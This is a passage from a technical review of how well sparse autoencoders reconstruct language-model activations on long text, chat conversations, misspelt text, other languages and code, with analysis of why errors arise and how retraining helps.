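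The SAEs trained on FineWeb raised the prediction loss noticeably more than those trained on the model's own text, and their results varied more across datasets. The SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues had expected text from outside the model to make SAEs less reliable, because it may contain material that the model has not learned to handle. That can't fully explain the difference, because the Pile also comes from outside the model. Variety seems a more likely explanation, since the Pile includes books, code and scientific papers, while FineWeb consists only of web pages.

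The experiment's small scale limits this evidence. Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, and the cross-dataset results come from a single random seed. More training on FineWeb might have included enough unusual pages to close the gap.

A change of dataset does not always make reconstruction much worse. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) trained SAEs for every layer of two models. The training text was 64% from the Pile, 35% conversations and 1% examples from a study of harmful model behaviour. They compared reconstruction on new text from this mixture with reconstruction on 500 documents from WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. The figures below, averaged over all layers, show the variance left unexplained and the loss not recovered, calculated from the variance explained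 and loss recovered that they reported.

| Model | Test text | L0 | Variance unexplained | Loss not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training mixture | 68.9 | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia | 70.5 | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training mixture | 64.6 | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia | 69.4 | 12.6% | 1.8% |

On Wikipedia, the unexplained variance rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen. Both changes are small compared with the variation between layers (a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points). But the Qwen SAEs used 7% more latents on Wikipedia, which may have kept the error down, and the share of the loss they failed to recover doubled. The zeroing baseline varies between texts, so splicing may not have done twice as much harm.

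Wikipedia is also an easy test for these SAEs, because the Pile includes Wikipedia articles. Upadhyaya and Sikdar use the SAEs to study how models respond to harmful requests in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, and a test on English Wikipedia articles doesn't measure the error on those prompts. For a third model they used SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, the release that did worst on Europarl. A check on translated sentences in each language would have been more relevant to their study.

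### Conversations

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the base model's SAEs on the chat model.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. When they spliced in the reconstructions, the base-model SAEs raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. The base-model SAEs were further behind on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

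Neither set of SAEs had been trained on conversations. For the chat-model SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues added the markers that surround a user's message and a model's reply to the same ordinary documents as before. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of changing the model, not how much better an SAE would do after training on real conversations.

*Llama Scope* also reported good results when SAEs trained on the base Llama-3.1-8B were spliced into the chat version and run on 4,000 conversations. Delta loss and L0 did not increase significantly except at the last layer. At layer 15, the larger SAE raised the loss by 0.162 nats in the base model but by only 0.090 in the chat model. The paper points out that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better, because predictions in the conversations may simply be less sensitive to errors. The two figures come from different models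 and different text, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

More recent work separates the change of model from the change of text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using 2 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a general collection of mostly web text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time. They tested the SAEs at three depths in each model under three conditions.

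| Model | Text | Change in FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Base | General | Starting point |
| Base | Conversations | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Conversations | Another 2–3% higher |

Most of the increase came from the text. Conversations were harder to reconstruct than general text even with the same model, and switching to the chat model added a further increase about half that size. If the figures are percentage points, the two changes together would raise an FVU of 0.20 to about 0.275. If they are relative increases, it would rise only to about 0.215. SAEs trained directly on the chat models with conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite seeing only a quarter as many tokens.

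The two Qwen models showed hardly any increase. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. That could explain why changing the model had little effect, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the small effect of changing the text, since the SAEs for Qwen were trained on the same general text as the others. Massive activations are another possible reason. If the test included the tokens that carry them, FVU would barely rise even if the SAE reconstructed everything outside the dominant direction poorly.

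### Why delta loss and FVU disagree on chat models

Lieberum and colleagues suggest why the two measures differ in their test. Further training may mostly change how strongly the model uses its existing features, while adding some new ones that are specific to chat and have little effect on the next token. An SAE made for the base model would reconstruct the existing features and miss the new ones. This would raise FVU but have little effect on delta loss, which reflects reconstruction errors only to the extent that they change the model's predictions.

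To see how this works, suppose that the error consists of two perpendicular parts, $e_1$ from features the base model already had and $e_2$ from new chat features. For small errors, we can approximate the two measures as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\lVert e_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert e_2 \rVert^2}{V}, \qquad \text{delta loss} \approx s_1\lVert e_1 \rVert^2 + s_2\lVert e_2 \rVert^2$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the activations, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the increases in loss per unit of squared error in the first and second parts of the error. Suppose $V$ is 100 and the two parts have squared lengths of 10 and 2. Missing the chat features then raises the FVU from 0.10 to 0.12, an increase of 20%. If $s_1$ is 0.02 nats and $s_2$ is 0.001, delta loss rises from 0.200 to 0.202, an increase of only 1%.

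Features with little effect on the average loss can still matter. A feature that determines whether the model refuses a request might affect only the first few tokens of a response, so missing it would hardly change the average loss over several hundred tokens. An analyst studying what chat training added to a model may be looking for this kind of feature. For that purpose, the higher FVU is a reason for concern even though the delta loss is low.

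Delta loss can even be negative on conversations. When Lieberum and colleagues tested users' messages instead of the model's responses, splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the prediction loss. They attribute this to chat training, which rewards good responses and gives the model no reason to predict what users will write. The base-model SAE may therefore remove something that made these predictions worse. A negative delta loss makes the reconstruction look better than perfect, but KL divergence would show that the predictions had changed.

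Galichin and colleagues provide some support for the idea that chat training mainly reuses existing features. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same general text and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the depth. For each selected token they computed

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

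where $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base-model SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The SAE was therefore capturing part of what had changed. It did so with largely different latents: of all the latents active in either version of the model, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

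A ratio below 1 is easy to achieve on these tokens because the two activations are far apart. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is $2(1-0.9) = 0.2$ times their squared length. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 then means an error of 6% to 14% of the squared length, and more if the similarity is lower. The SAE could still be missing some new chat features altogether.

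### Typing errors and unusual style

Suresh and colleagues tested misspelt text on a small language model trained only on clean children's stories. In each selected word, they either swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one close to it on the keyboard, or switched between capital and small letters. The misspelt stories keep the content and length of the originals. They also keep the same number of tokens, because each token is one character. This avoids the differences in token count that complicate comparisons between languages.

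The number of different latents active at some point in a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. In layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher with an error in every word than for clean text. Unlike L0, this number is counted over the whole story. A misspelt story contains a greater variety of letter sequences, so it might activate more latents in total even if each character activated no more than before.

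The energy score, which adds the reconstruction error to a weighted measure of latent activity, also rose. Its average was higher for two other kinds of unusual text as well:

| Language model | Text | Mean energy score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Clean children's stories | 527.9 | |
| Small model | Stories with errors in 50% of words | 568.7 | +8% |
| Small model | Modern English poetry | 558.0 | +6% |
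| Small model | Shakespeare | 600.4 | +14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean children's stories | 771.8 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with errors in 80% of words | 858.9 | +11% |

The ranking makes sense, since Shakespeare's English is further from a modern children's story than modern poetry is. Suresh and colleagues report that reconstruction error and the number of active latents both increased on the Shakespeare and the poetry. The combined score doesn't show how much each contributed, so it can't be compared with the 12% increase in squared error that *Llama Scope* found on long documents.

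The small model's training data also contained no misspelt words or verse, so these inputs are more unusual for it than for the large models used in practice, whose training data contains many examples of both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for clean and misspelt stories overlapped more, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to its larger and more varied training data.

Typing errors also make the language model itself less accurate. When only 5% of the words in each question had errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Some of what looks like an SAE failure may therefore come from a model that is already in an unusual state. Comparing words with similar prediction loss would help show how much.

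The same SAE for Llama 3.1 8B had more active latents on the last token of successful jailbreaks than on the last token of failed ones. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests that it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 of them, and 4,571 succeeded. Both groups were jailbreaks from one dataset, so the difference can't come from comparing jailbreaks with harmless requests. The difference was modest. A classifier that used only the number of additional active latents was right for about 68% of the prompts. The number of active latents also doesn't directly measure reconstruction error.

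### How strong the evidence is

The ratings below refer to reconstruction error, so a finding based only on delta loss or the number of active latents gets a low rating, even if the effect is large.

| Input | Finding | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text far beyond the training length | Steep rise in error, worst in early layers | Tests of the 2024 GPT-2 small SAEs | Strong for these SAEs |
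| Text far beyond the training length | Error 12% higher, L0 10% higher | He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate: the documents may also differ in subject |
| First few tokens of a text | Error close to zero | Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 | Strong: similar across models and layers |
| Rare tokens | Higher error and more active latents | *Tokenized SAEs*, GPT-2 small | Moderate: tokens tested without context |
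| Multilingual parliamentary speeches | Highest delta loss of the subsets tested | Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 | Weak: no matched control |
| Formulaic mathematics | Lowest delta loss of the subsets tested | Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 | Weak: predictions may be insensitive to errors |
| Datasets other than the training text | Worse results after training on web pages alone | Cho and colleagues, five models | Weak to moderate: short training, one seed |
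| English Wikipedia | Little or no increase in error | Upadhyaya and Sikdar, two models | Moderate, but the training text was similar |
| Conversations | FVU 7–8% higher, mostly because of the text | Galichin and colleagues, six models | Strong for a small increase, except in Qwen |
| Misspelt stories | Higher energy score, more latents in use | Suresh and colleagues, two models | Moderate: well matched, but a combined score |
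| Shakespeare and poetry | Higher error and more active latents | Suresh and colleagues, small model | Moderate for this model, weak for large ones |
| Successful jailbreaks | More active latents on the last token | Suresh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Weak: error not reported separately |

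## Why some inputs are reconstructed poorly

An SAE has a limited number of latents, activates only a few of them on each token, and can add only one fixed direction per active latent. Each of these limits can make some inputs, such as long documents, rare tokens or French sentences, harder to reconstruct. The limits should produce different patterns in a batch, so an analyst can often test which one is responsible.

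### Rare features

Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so the value of a latent depends on how often its feature occurs as well as on how strong the feature is. Suppose a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with strength $s$ and in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Without a latent for it, the squared error on those tokens is higher by $s^2$. With one, the loss on them rises only by the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ for one more active latent. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

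$$p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore, a latent for a feature of squared size 1 that occurs on one token in 1,000 reduces the average squared error per token by 0.001. A latent for a feature of squared size 100 that occurs on one token in a million reduces it by only 0.0001. If the dictionary has room for one more latent, training therefore favours the common feature, even though omitting the rare one causes a hundred times as much error on each token where it occurs.

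In a batch where one token in ten has the rare feature, the missing latent raises the average squared error by 10, for example from 10 to 20.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives the same ordering for features of equal size. The derivation assumes that features are perpendicular and that each latent represents only one of them. The loss is then a sum over features, and the best use of $N$ latents is to represent the $N$ most common features, one each. Real SAEs break both assumptions, as the absorbed word "short" shows, but the ordering seems roughly right. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, latents for concepts appeared approximately in order of how often the concepts occur.

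Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found that for SAEs on GPT-2, a latent's frequency is roughly proportional to $1/(r + 6.8)$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common. If the model's own features follow the same curve, covering features that are ten times rarer takes a dictionary about ten times as wide.

The rarest latents were active even less often than this curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that they receive too few training updates to become useful, which makes them rarer still. A rare feature may therefore be poorly reconstructed even if it has a latent. Some latents stop activating. In one SAE with 34 million latents, 64.7% were inactive, so the number of latents in a dictionary can greatly overstate what it covers.

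If rarity is the cause of a blind spot, the errors should share a few directions and occur mainly on tokens with the feature the SAE is missing. A wider SAE, or one trained on more text containing that feature, should reduce these errors. L0 is a less reliable sign, because an SAE without the right latent may use several others to approximate the missing direction, which can raise L0.

### A limited number of active latents

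An SAE can also reconstruct a token poorly even when its dictionary has every latent the token requires. Suppose a TopK SAE activates 50 latents per token, and a token has 80 equally strong features in perpendicular directions. The SAE reconstructs 50 of them and misses the other 30, which make up 37.5% of the activation's squared length.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, demonstrated this effect with five artificial clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance, but their points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. With $k$ at 40, the clusters with 62 and 126 dimensions would be blind spots. JumpReLU SAEs activated more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and explained more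 than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

The same thing happened in a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Different parts of speech varied along different numbers of dimensions, and TopK SAEs needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each one well.

BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of setting a fixed limit for each token. If half the tokens have 20 features and half have 80, an average of 50 latents is enough for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with a billion tokens of web text. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest active latents were mostly start-of-text markers, whose activations contain little information.

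With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK gave lower reconstruction error and lower delta loss than TopK on both models. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity tested, but lower delta loss only when the SAEs were sparsest. These scores are averages over web text, so they don't show whether the gains came from the inputs that TopK reconstructs worst.

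Ayonrinde independently proposed the same rule under the name Mutual Choice, along with a variant called Feature Choice. Feature Choice limits how many tokens in a batch each latent can be active on, with a higher limit for common latents. This kept every latent in use. But in a batch of only French text, the latents for French would reach their limits, and the SAE would omit them from the remaining tokens. So an analyst would have to replace the limits with fixed thresholds before testing such an SAE on a slice.

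If a limited budget is the cause, the error of a TopK SAE or the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE should rise with the number of features on a token. One test that takes little compute is to raise $k$ on the batch without retraining. If the error falls much more on the batch than on the control, the dictionary already contains useful latents that the budget excluded. Widening the dictionary at the same $k$ should help much less.

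### Curved and dense features

Some features do not fit the description of a single direction with a variable strength. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop. The model seems to use these shapes, because moving an activation gradually from one value towards the next changed its predictions smoothly.

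A circle of radius 1 shows why an SAE needs extra latents to reconstruct a curve. Four latents pointing along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, but most points need two of them. The SAE can also space its latents evenly around the circle and use only the one nearest to each point. The squared error is then $\sin^2$ of the angle between the point and that latent. On average, this leaves 18% of the variance unexplained with 4 latents, 5% with 8, and 0.6% with 24.

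The sparsity penalty favours covering the circle with many latents in this way. A penalty that counts active latents falls by half when one latent is active instead of two. Under an L1 penalty, the exact solution has an average total strength of $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, while a single latent needs a strength of at most 1. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on such a circle with an L1 penalty, the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

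Common curved features could therefore take latents away from rare features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple directions. An SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because nearly all its latents went to the curve. This happens if adding latents reduces the error on the curve slowly enough, compared with how fast frequency drops from the common features to the rare ones. Nobody knows whether real features meet this condition. On artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from more latents, which suggests the problem may be mild.

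To study how SAEs represent curved features in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens and selected the latents that best reconstructed each curve. Reconstruction kept improving with more latents, well past the number that the curve's dimensions would require. Each latent covered part of the curve, and many overlapped. In the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

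The study covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and it stresses that an SAE can reconstruct a curve well while scattering it over many latents. Its results therefore concern how SAEs represent curves and are not evidence that curved features cause blind spots. A blind spot could still arise on a part of a curve that is rare in the training data. For example, if few training documents mention the 1640s, few latents may cover that part of a curve representing years. An analyst could check this by plotting reconstruction error against the year in otherwise identical sentences.

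Hindupur and colleagues found a further mismatch between the shape of features and the design of SAEs. A JumpReLU latent is active on everything beyond a flat boundary, so it can't single out a cluster near the origin if other clusters lie further out in the same direction. In their two-dimensional test, no JumpReLU latent scored above 0.5 on such a cluster (1 means the latent is active on the whole cluster and nothing else). This score measures how well a latent matches a concept, so the SAE may still reconstruct the cluster accurately.

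Dense features, present on a large share of tokens, cause a different problem. *Gemma Scope* SAEs and others contain latents active on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), these latents mostly come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Their number stabilizes early in training, so they probably reflect something lasting in the activations.

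One such pair takes up at most one active latent per token, but a dense signal spread over hundreds of dimensions would need too many. Suppose part of the activation is random noise with equal variance in 500 perpendicular directions, and the SAE has one latent for each direction and another for its opposite. Even if the SAE used all 50 active latents on the largest noise components, it would miss about 56% of the noise's squared length. Gao and colleagues suspected that something like this explains why their reconstruction error appeared to level off above zero as SAEs grew.

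A dense signal can cause a blind spot only if it is larger on some inputs than on others, because a signal of constant size raises the error on all text. If it does cause one, a wider dictionary would do little to reduce the extra error on those inputs.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels and colleagues examined the errors of existing SAEs to find out what they consist of. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from the Pile and fitted a vector $a$ on 150,000 activations so that

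$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

When tested on 97,000 other activations, this linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. It did worse in the first few and last few layers.

Features missing from the autoencoder would produce this result. Suppose the error consists entirely of such features, in perpendicular directions $d_i$, and each is either absent from the input or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. If $a$ is the sum of all the vectors $s_i d_i$, each missing feature present in the input adds $s_i^2$ to both $a \cdot x$ and the squared error. With two missing features of strengths 2 and 3, both quantities equal 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present.

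However, the size of the error could be predictable for other reasons. If the SAE reconstructed French text poorly, a direction that encodes "this text is French" would predict the high error, whatever caused it. So $a$ might help find blind spots, since the latents with directions most similar to $a$ indicate what the poorly reconstructed text has in common.

To separate the linearly predictable part of the error from the remainder, Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$:

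$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear part of the error, and $r$ is the nonlinear part. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, with smaller shares in wider SAEs and in SAEs with more active latents. Reconstructions that are too short don't fully explain the linear part, because $Bx$ would then point in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

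The main finding of Engels and colleagues is that, in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear part of the FVU shrank as the SAEs widened at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In an invented example, a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30, 40% of it linear, and a wider one has an FVU of 0.22, 18% of it linear. The nonlinear part is then about 0.18 in both.

The pattern also held for individual tokens, which would explain why larger SAEs do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. If most of a token's error is nonlinear, a wider SAE leaves that error almost unchanged. A small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well, though less well when the two SAEs differed greatly in size.

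Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

- features that the SAE has no latent for
- dense signals that a few latents can't represent
- mistakes in how strongly the SAE activates the latents it has.

To connect these sources with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, the researchers used an SAE's own output as artificial activations, so that they knew the correct latents. They removed some latents to imitate missing features. Adding noise to the activations, to imitate a dense signal, produced mostly linear error that would persist in a very wide SAE. Adding noise to the reconstruction, to imitate the SAE's own mistakes, produced mostly nonlinear error.

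On this evidence, the linear part contains missing features and dense signals, and the nonlinear part contains mostly the SAE's own mistakes. But in a second test, where the artificial activations were sums of random directions with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, a nonlinear part appeared even without noise. A linear function can't fully separate missing features from learned ones when their directions overlap, so some of the nonlinear error in real SAEs may also come from missing features.

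In the other layers, the nonlinear part of the error fell somewhat as SAEs widened, and in all of the layers tested it fell when more latents were active. It is therefore a lower limit on the error only for SAEs of a given sparsity at certain layers, and a different design might get below it.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the encoder was selecting the wrong latents. An SAE selects its latents in a single step, which is fast but not always accurate. They replaced this step with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each token, and kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. On ordinary text, the encoder's selection of latents therefore accounts for little of the error. It could matter more on a blind-spot batch, because the encoder was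 trained on fewer such inputs. If gradient pursuit reduces the error much more on the batch than on the control, the dictionary is adequate and the encoder is selecting the wrong latents.

None of these experiments compared kinds of text, but an analyst can apply the same split to a batch. If the additional error on the batch is mostly linear, missing features are a plausible cause, and a wider SAE may help. If it is mostly nonlinear, increasing the width alone probably won't help. The analyst should fit $B$ on text that includes inputs like those in the batch. A matrix fitted only on general text might predict the batch's errors poorly, which would make the nonlinear part look larger than it is. Fitting $B$ takes a lot of data because it has millions of entries.

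### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

The calculation for rare features ranks each feature without considering how it relates to the others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that these relations must meet if no small change to the SAE's latents can lower the loss, assuming an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder. An SAE that violates one of these conditions on some text is not optimal for that text.

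The first condition concerns pairs of latents. Let $z_j^{(i)}$ be the strength of latent $j$ on token $i$, let $\bar{z}_j$ be its average over all tokens, and let $\theta_{dj}$ be the angle between the directions of latents $d$ and $j$. An optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$\max_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0} \frac{z_j^{(i)}}{\bar{z}_j} \;\geq\; 1 - \cos\theta_{dj}$$

This condition requires latent $j$ to sometimes be reasonably active while latent $d$ is off, which is easy to satisfy. If latent $j$ has a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens, its average is 0.05, so an ordinary activation is 100 times the average, and the right-hand side never exceeds 2. In practice, a pair fails only if latent $j$ is never active without latent $d$.

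In Dorrell's example, one latent represents dogs and another represents labradors. Suppose the dog latent points along $(1,0)$, the labrador latent points along $(0,1)$, and a labrador activates both with strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing along $(1,1)$ gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty. Training therefore favours a labrador latent that includes the dog direction and a dog latent that is off for labradors. For the same reason, a latent for words starting with S is not active on "short".

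A stricter version of the condition covers larger sets of latents. A single weighted average of the activity patterns seen while latent $d$ is off must satisfy the requirement for every other latent in the set.

Another condition determines which missing features can stay in the error. Let $u$ be a direction in the error and $s$ the error's component along it on each token, measured from its mean. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $s$ and $\theta_{du}$ for the angle between $u$ and latent $d$, the condition is

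$$-\sigma^2 \cos\theta_{du} \;\in\; \lambda\,[\,s_{\min},\, s_{\max}\,]$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values of $s$ on tokens where latent $d$ is off. A missing feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each latent is off, in other words if it occurs independently of what the SAE has learned. A higher $\lambda$ widens the range and so lets more features stay.

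A missing feature that occurs only together with a learned one generally can't stay in the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent has to tilt towards the labrador direction. In an intermediate case, a missing feature for the colour yellow might be strong in daytime scenes and weak otherwise. It can then stay in the error unless its direction is roughly opposite to that of the daytime latent.

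Dorrell's theory also clarifies why rarity matters. With an L1 penalty, adding a latent can lower the loss whenever the error on any token is longer than $\lambda$, however rare that token is. An SAE with unlimited latents would therefore have one for every such token. Rare features are left out only because the dictionary has a limited size and they compete with common ones for latents.

### Dorrell's tests on GPT-2

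Dorrell checked these conditions on Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs, mainly the one for layer 8, which has 24,576 latents. These are the SAEs that fail on long text, but he tested them on 128-token pieces of text, the length they were trained on. Each test used about 65,000 tokens. The pair test covered every latent active on more than 0.5% of tokens, which on the training text meant about 3,700 latents and 14 million ordered pairs.

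| Text | Pairs of latents | Larger sets of latents | Error score (passes up to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (the training text) | No failures | No failures | 0.19–0.35 |
| English Wikipedia | No failures | No failures | 0.19–0.35 |
| French and German Wikipedia | Some failures | No failures | 0.19–0.35 |
| Computer code | Some failures | 2 of 25 latents tested | 1.0–1.9 |

The error score compares the $\lambda$ used in training with the $\lambda$ that would be needed to satisfy the condition on the error. The ranges include SAEs of several widths. For larger sets, Dorrell tested only the 25 latents that came closest to failing with a single partner, so he may have missed some failures.

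The failing pairs show how latents change their role on unfamiliar text. One latent responds to foreign words in English documents, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it is active so often that a latent for words like "as" never activates without it, although the two are almost never active together on English text. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces is active so often that another latent, which responds to islands and beaches in English text, never activates without it.

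The failure on code also involves the error. The latents responsible line up with the largest direction in the error, which separates indentation from fragments of variable names. On web text, most of these latents respond to formatting or unusual characters. The SAE therefore seems to lack useful latents for the structure of code. This failure was marginal for the main SAE, where four latents exceeded the limit, none by more than 5%. It was much clearer for an SAE with only 768 latents.

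These tests do not measure how large the reconstruction error is, as Dorrell's other experiment shows. He applied the layer 8 SAE to activations from other layers and reported both the FVU and the number of failing pairs.

| Layer | FVU | Failing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

At layer 7, the FVU was more than twice that at layer 8, yet no pair failed. At layer 10, the SAE did worse than predicting the mean, but only three pairs failed. An SAE can thus pass the pair test and still reconstruct a batch badly, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

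A failure shows that the dictionary differs from the one that training on the batch's own text would produce. On French and German, the most direct sign of a higher error comes from a different measurement, the error's standard deviation along its largest directions. This was 4 to 9, compared with about 3 on the training text, which corresponds to roughly two to nine times the squared error along those directions. The comparison had no matched control, so language may not be the only cause.

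## Retraining on the inputs that were missed

The obvious way to fix a blind spot is to train an SAE on more of the text it reconstructs poorly. Retraining also tests what caused the blind spot. An SAE may reconstruct French poorly because its training data contained little French, or because French activations are hard to express as a sum of a few fixed directions. If an SAE of the same size and sparsity does well after training on enough French, the gap came from the data. If it does no better, the cause is the method or the activations themselves.

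### Using retraining as a test

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.10 on general text and 0.30 on a batch. The analyst trains a new SAE with the same number of latents and the same L0 on a mixture that contains much more text like the batch. The result could look like one of these invented cases:

| FVU on new text like the batch | FVU on general text | Likely cause of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
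| 0.12 | 0.10 | The training data contained too little such text |
| 0.12 | 0.16 | The dictionary is too small to cover both kinds of text |
| 0.28 | 0.10 | The SAE design or the activations |

An SAE trained only on the missed text can use its whole dictionary for that text, so better reconstruction doesn't show whether the original SAE had too few examples of it or too few latents. If the analyst continues training an existing SAE, a control SAE should get the same amount of additional training on general text. Otherwise, the improvement could come from longer training alone.

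### A new SAE for the missed text

A 2024 experiment compared two SAEs that differed only in their training text. The researchers trained both on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens for each. They trained one on text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chatbots. They put the Pile text into the model's chat format so that both datasets had the same markers around each message.

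| Training text | Test text | L0 | FVU | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.188 | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.246 | 0.502 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.192 | 0.280 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 0.259 | 0.616 |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind left about a third more variance unexplained, even though it used more latents. The SAE trained on conversations did as well on them as the Pile SAE did on the Pile, so conversations were not inherently harder to reconstruct. The pattern is clear, even though the scores come from only 20 texts of 2,048 tokens per dataset.

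The researchers then looked at one direction that matters for safety. The refusal direction is the average difference between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They computed it from 64 pairs of instructions, at the last token of each. Writing $\bar{x}$ for average activations and $\bar{f}$ for average latent strengths, the true direction and the SAE's version of it are

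$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}})$$

The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction, so only the latents contribute to $\hat{r}$. The SAE trained on conversations gave an $\hat{r}$ with a higher cosine similarity to the true direction $r$ and a smaller relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$.

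The conversation SAE also needed far fewer latents to approximate $r$. For each SAE, the researchers took the $k$ latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, and refitted their weights to match $r$ as closely as possible. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to match $r$ better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. The two most important latents in the conversation SAE were active just after harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, one of the top three was active mostly on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

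A difference this large would be hard to predict from the FVUs of 0.246 and 0.188 alone, because the refusal direction contributes little to an average over whole conversations.

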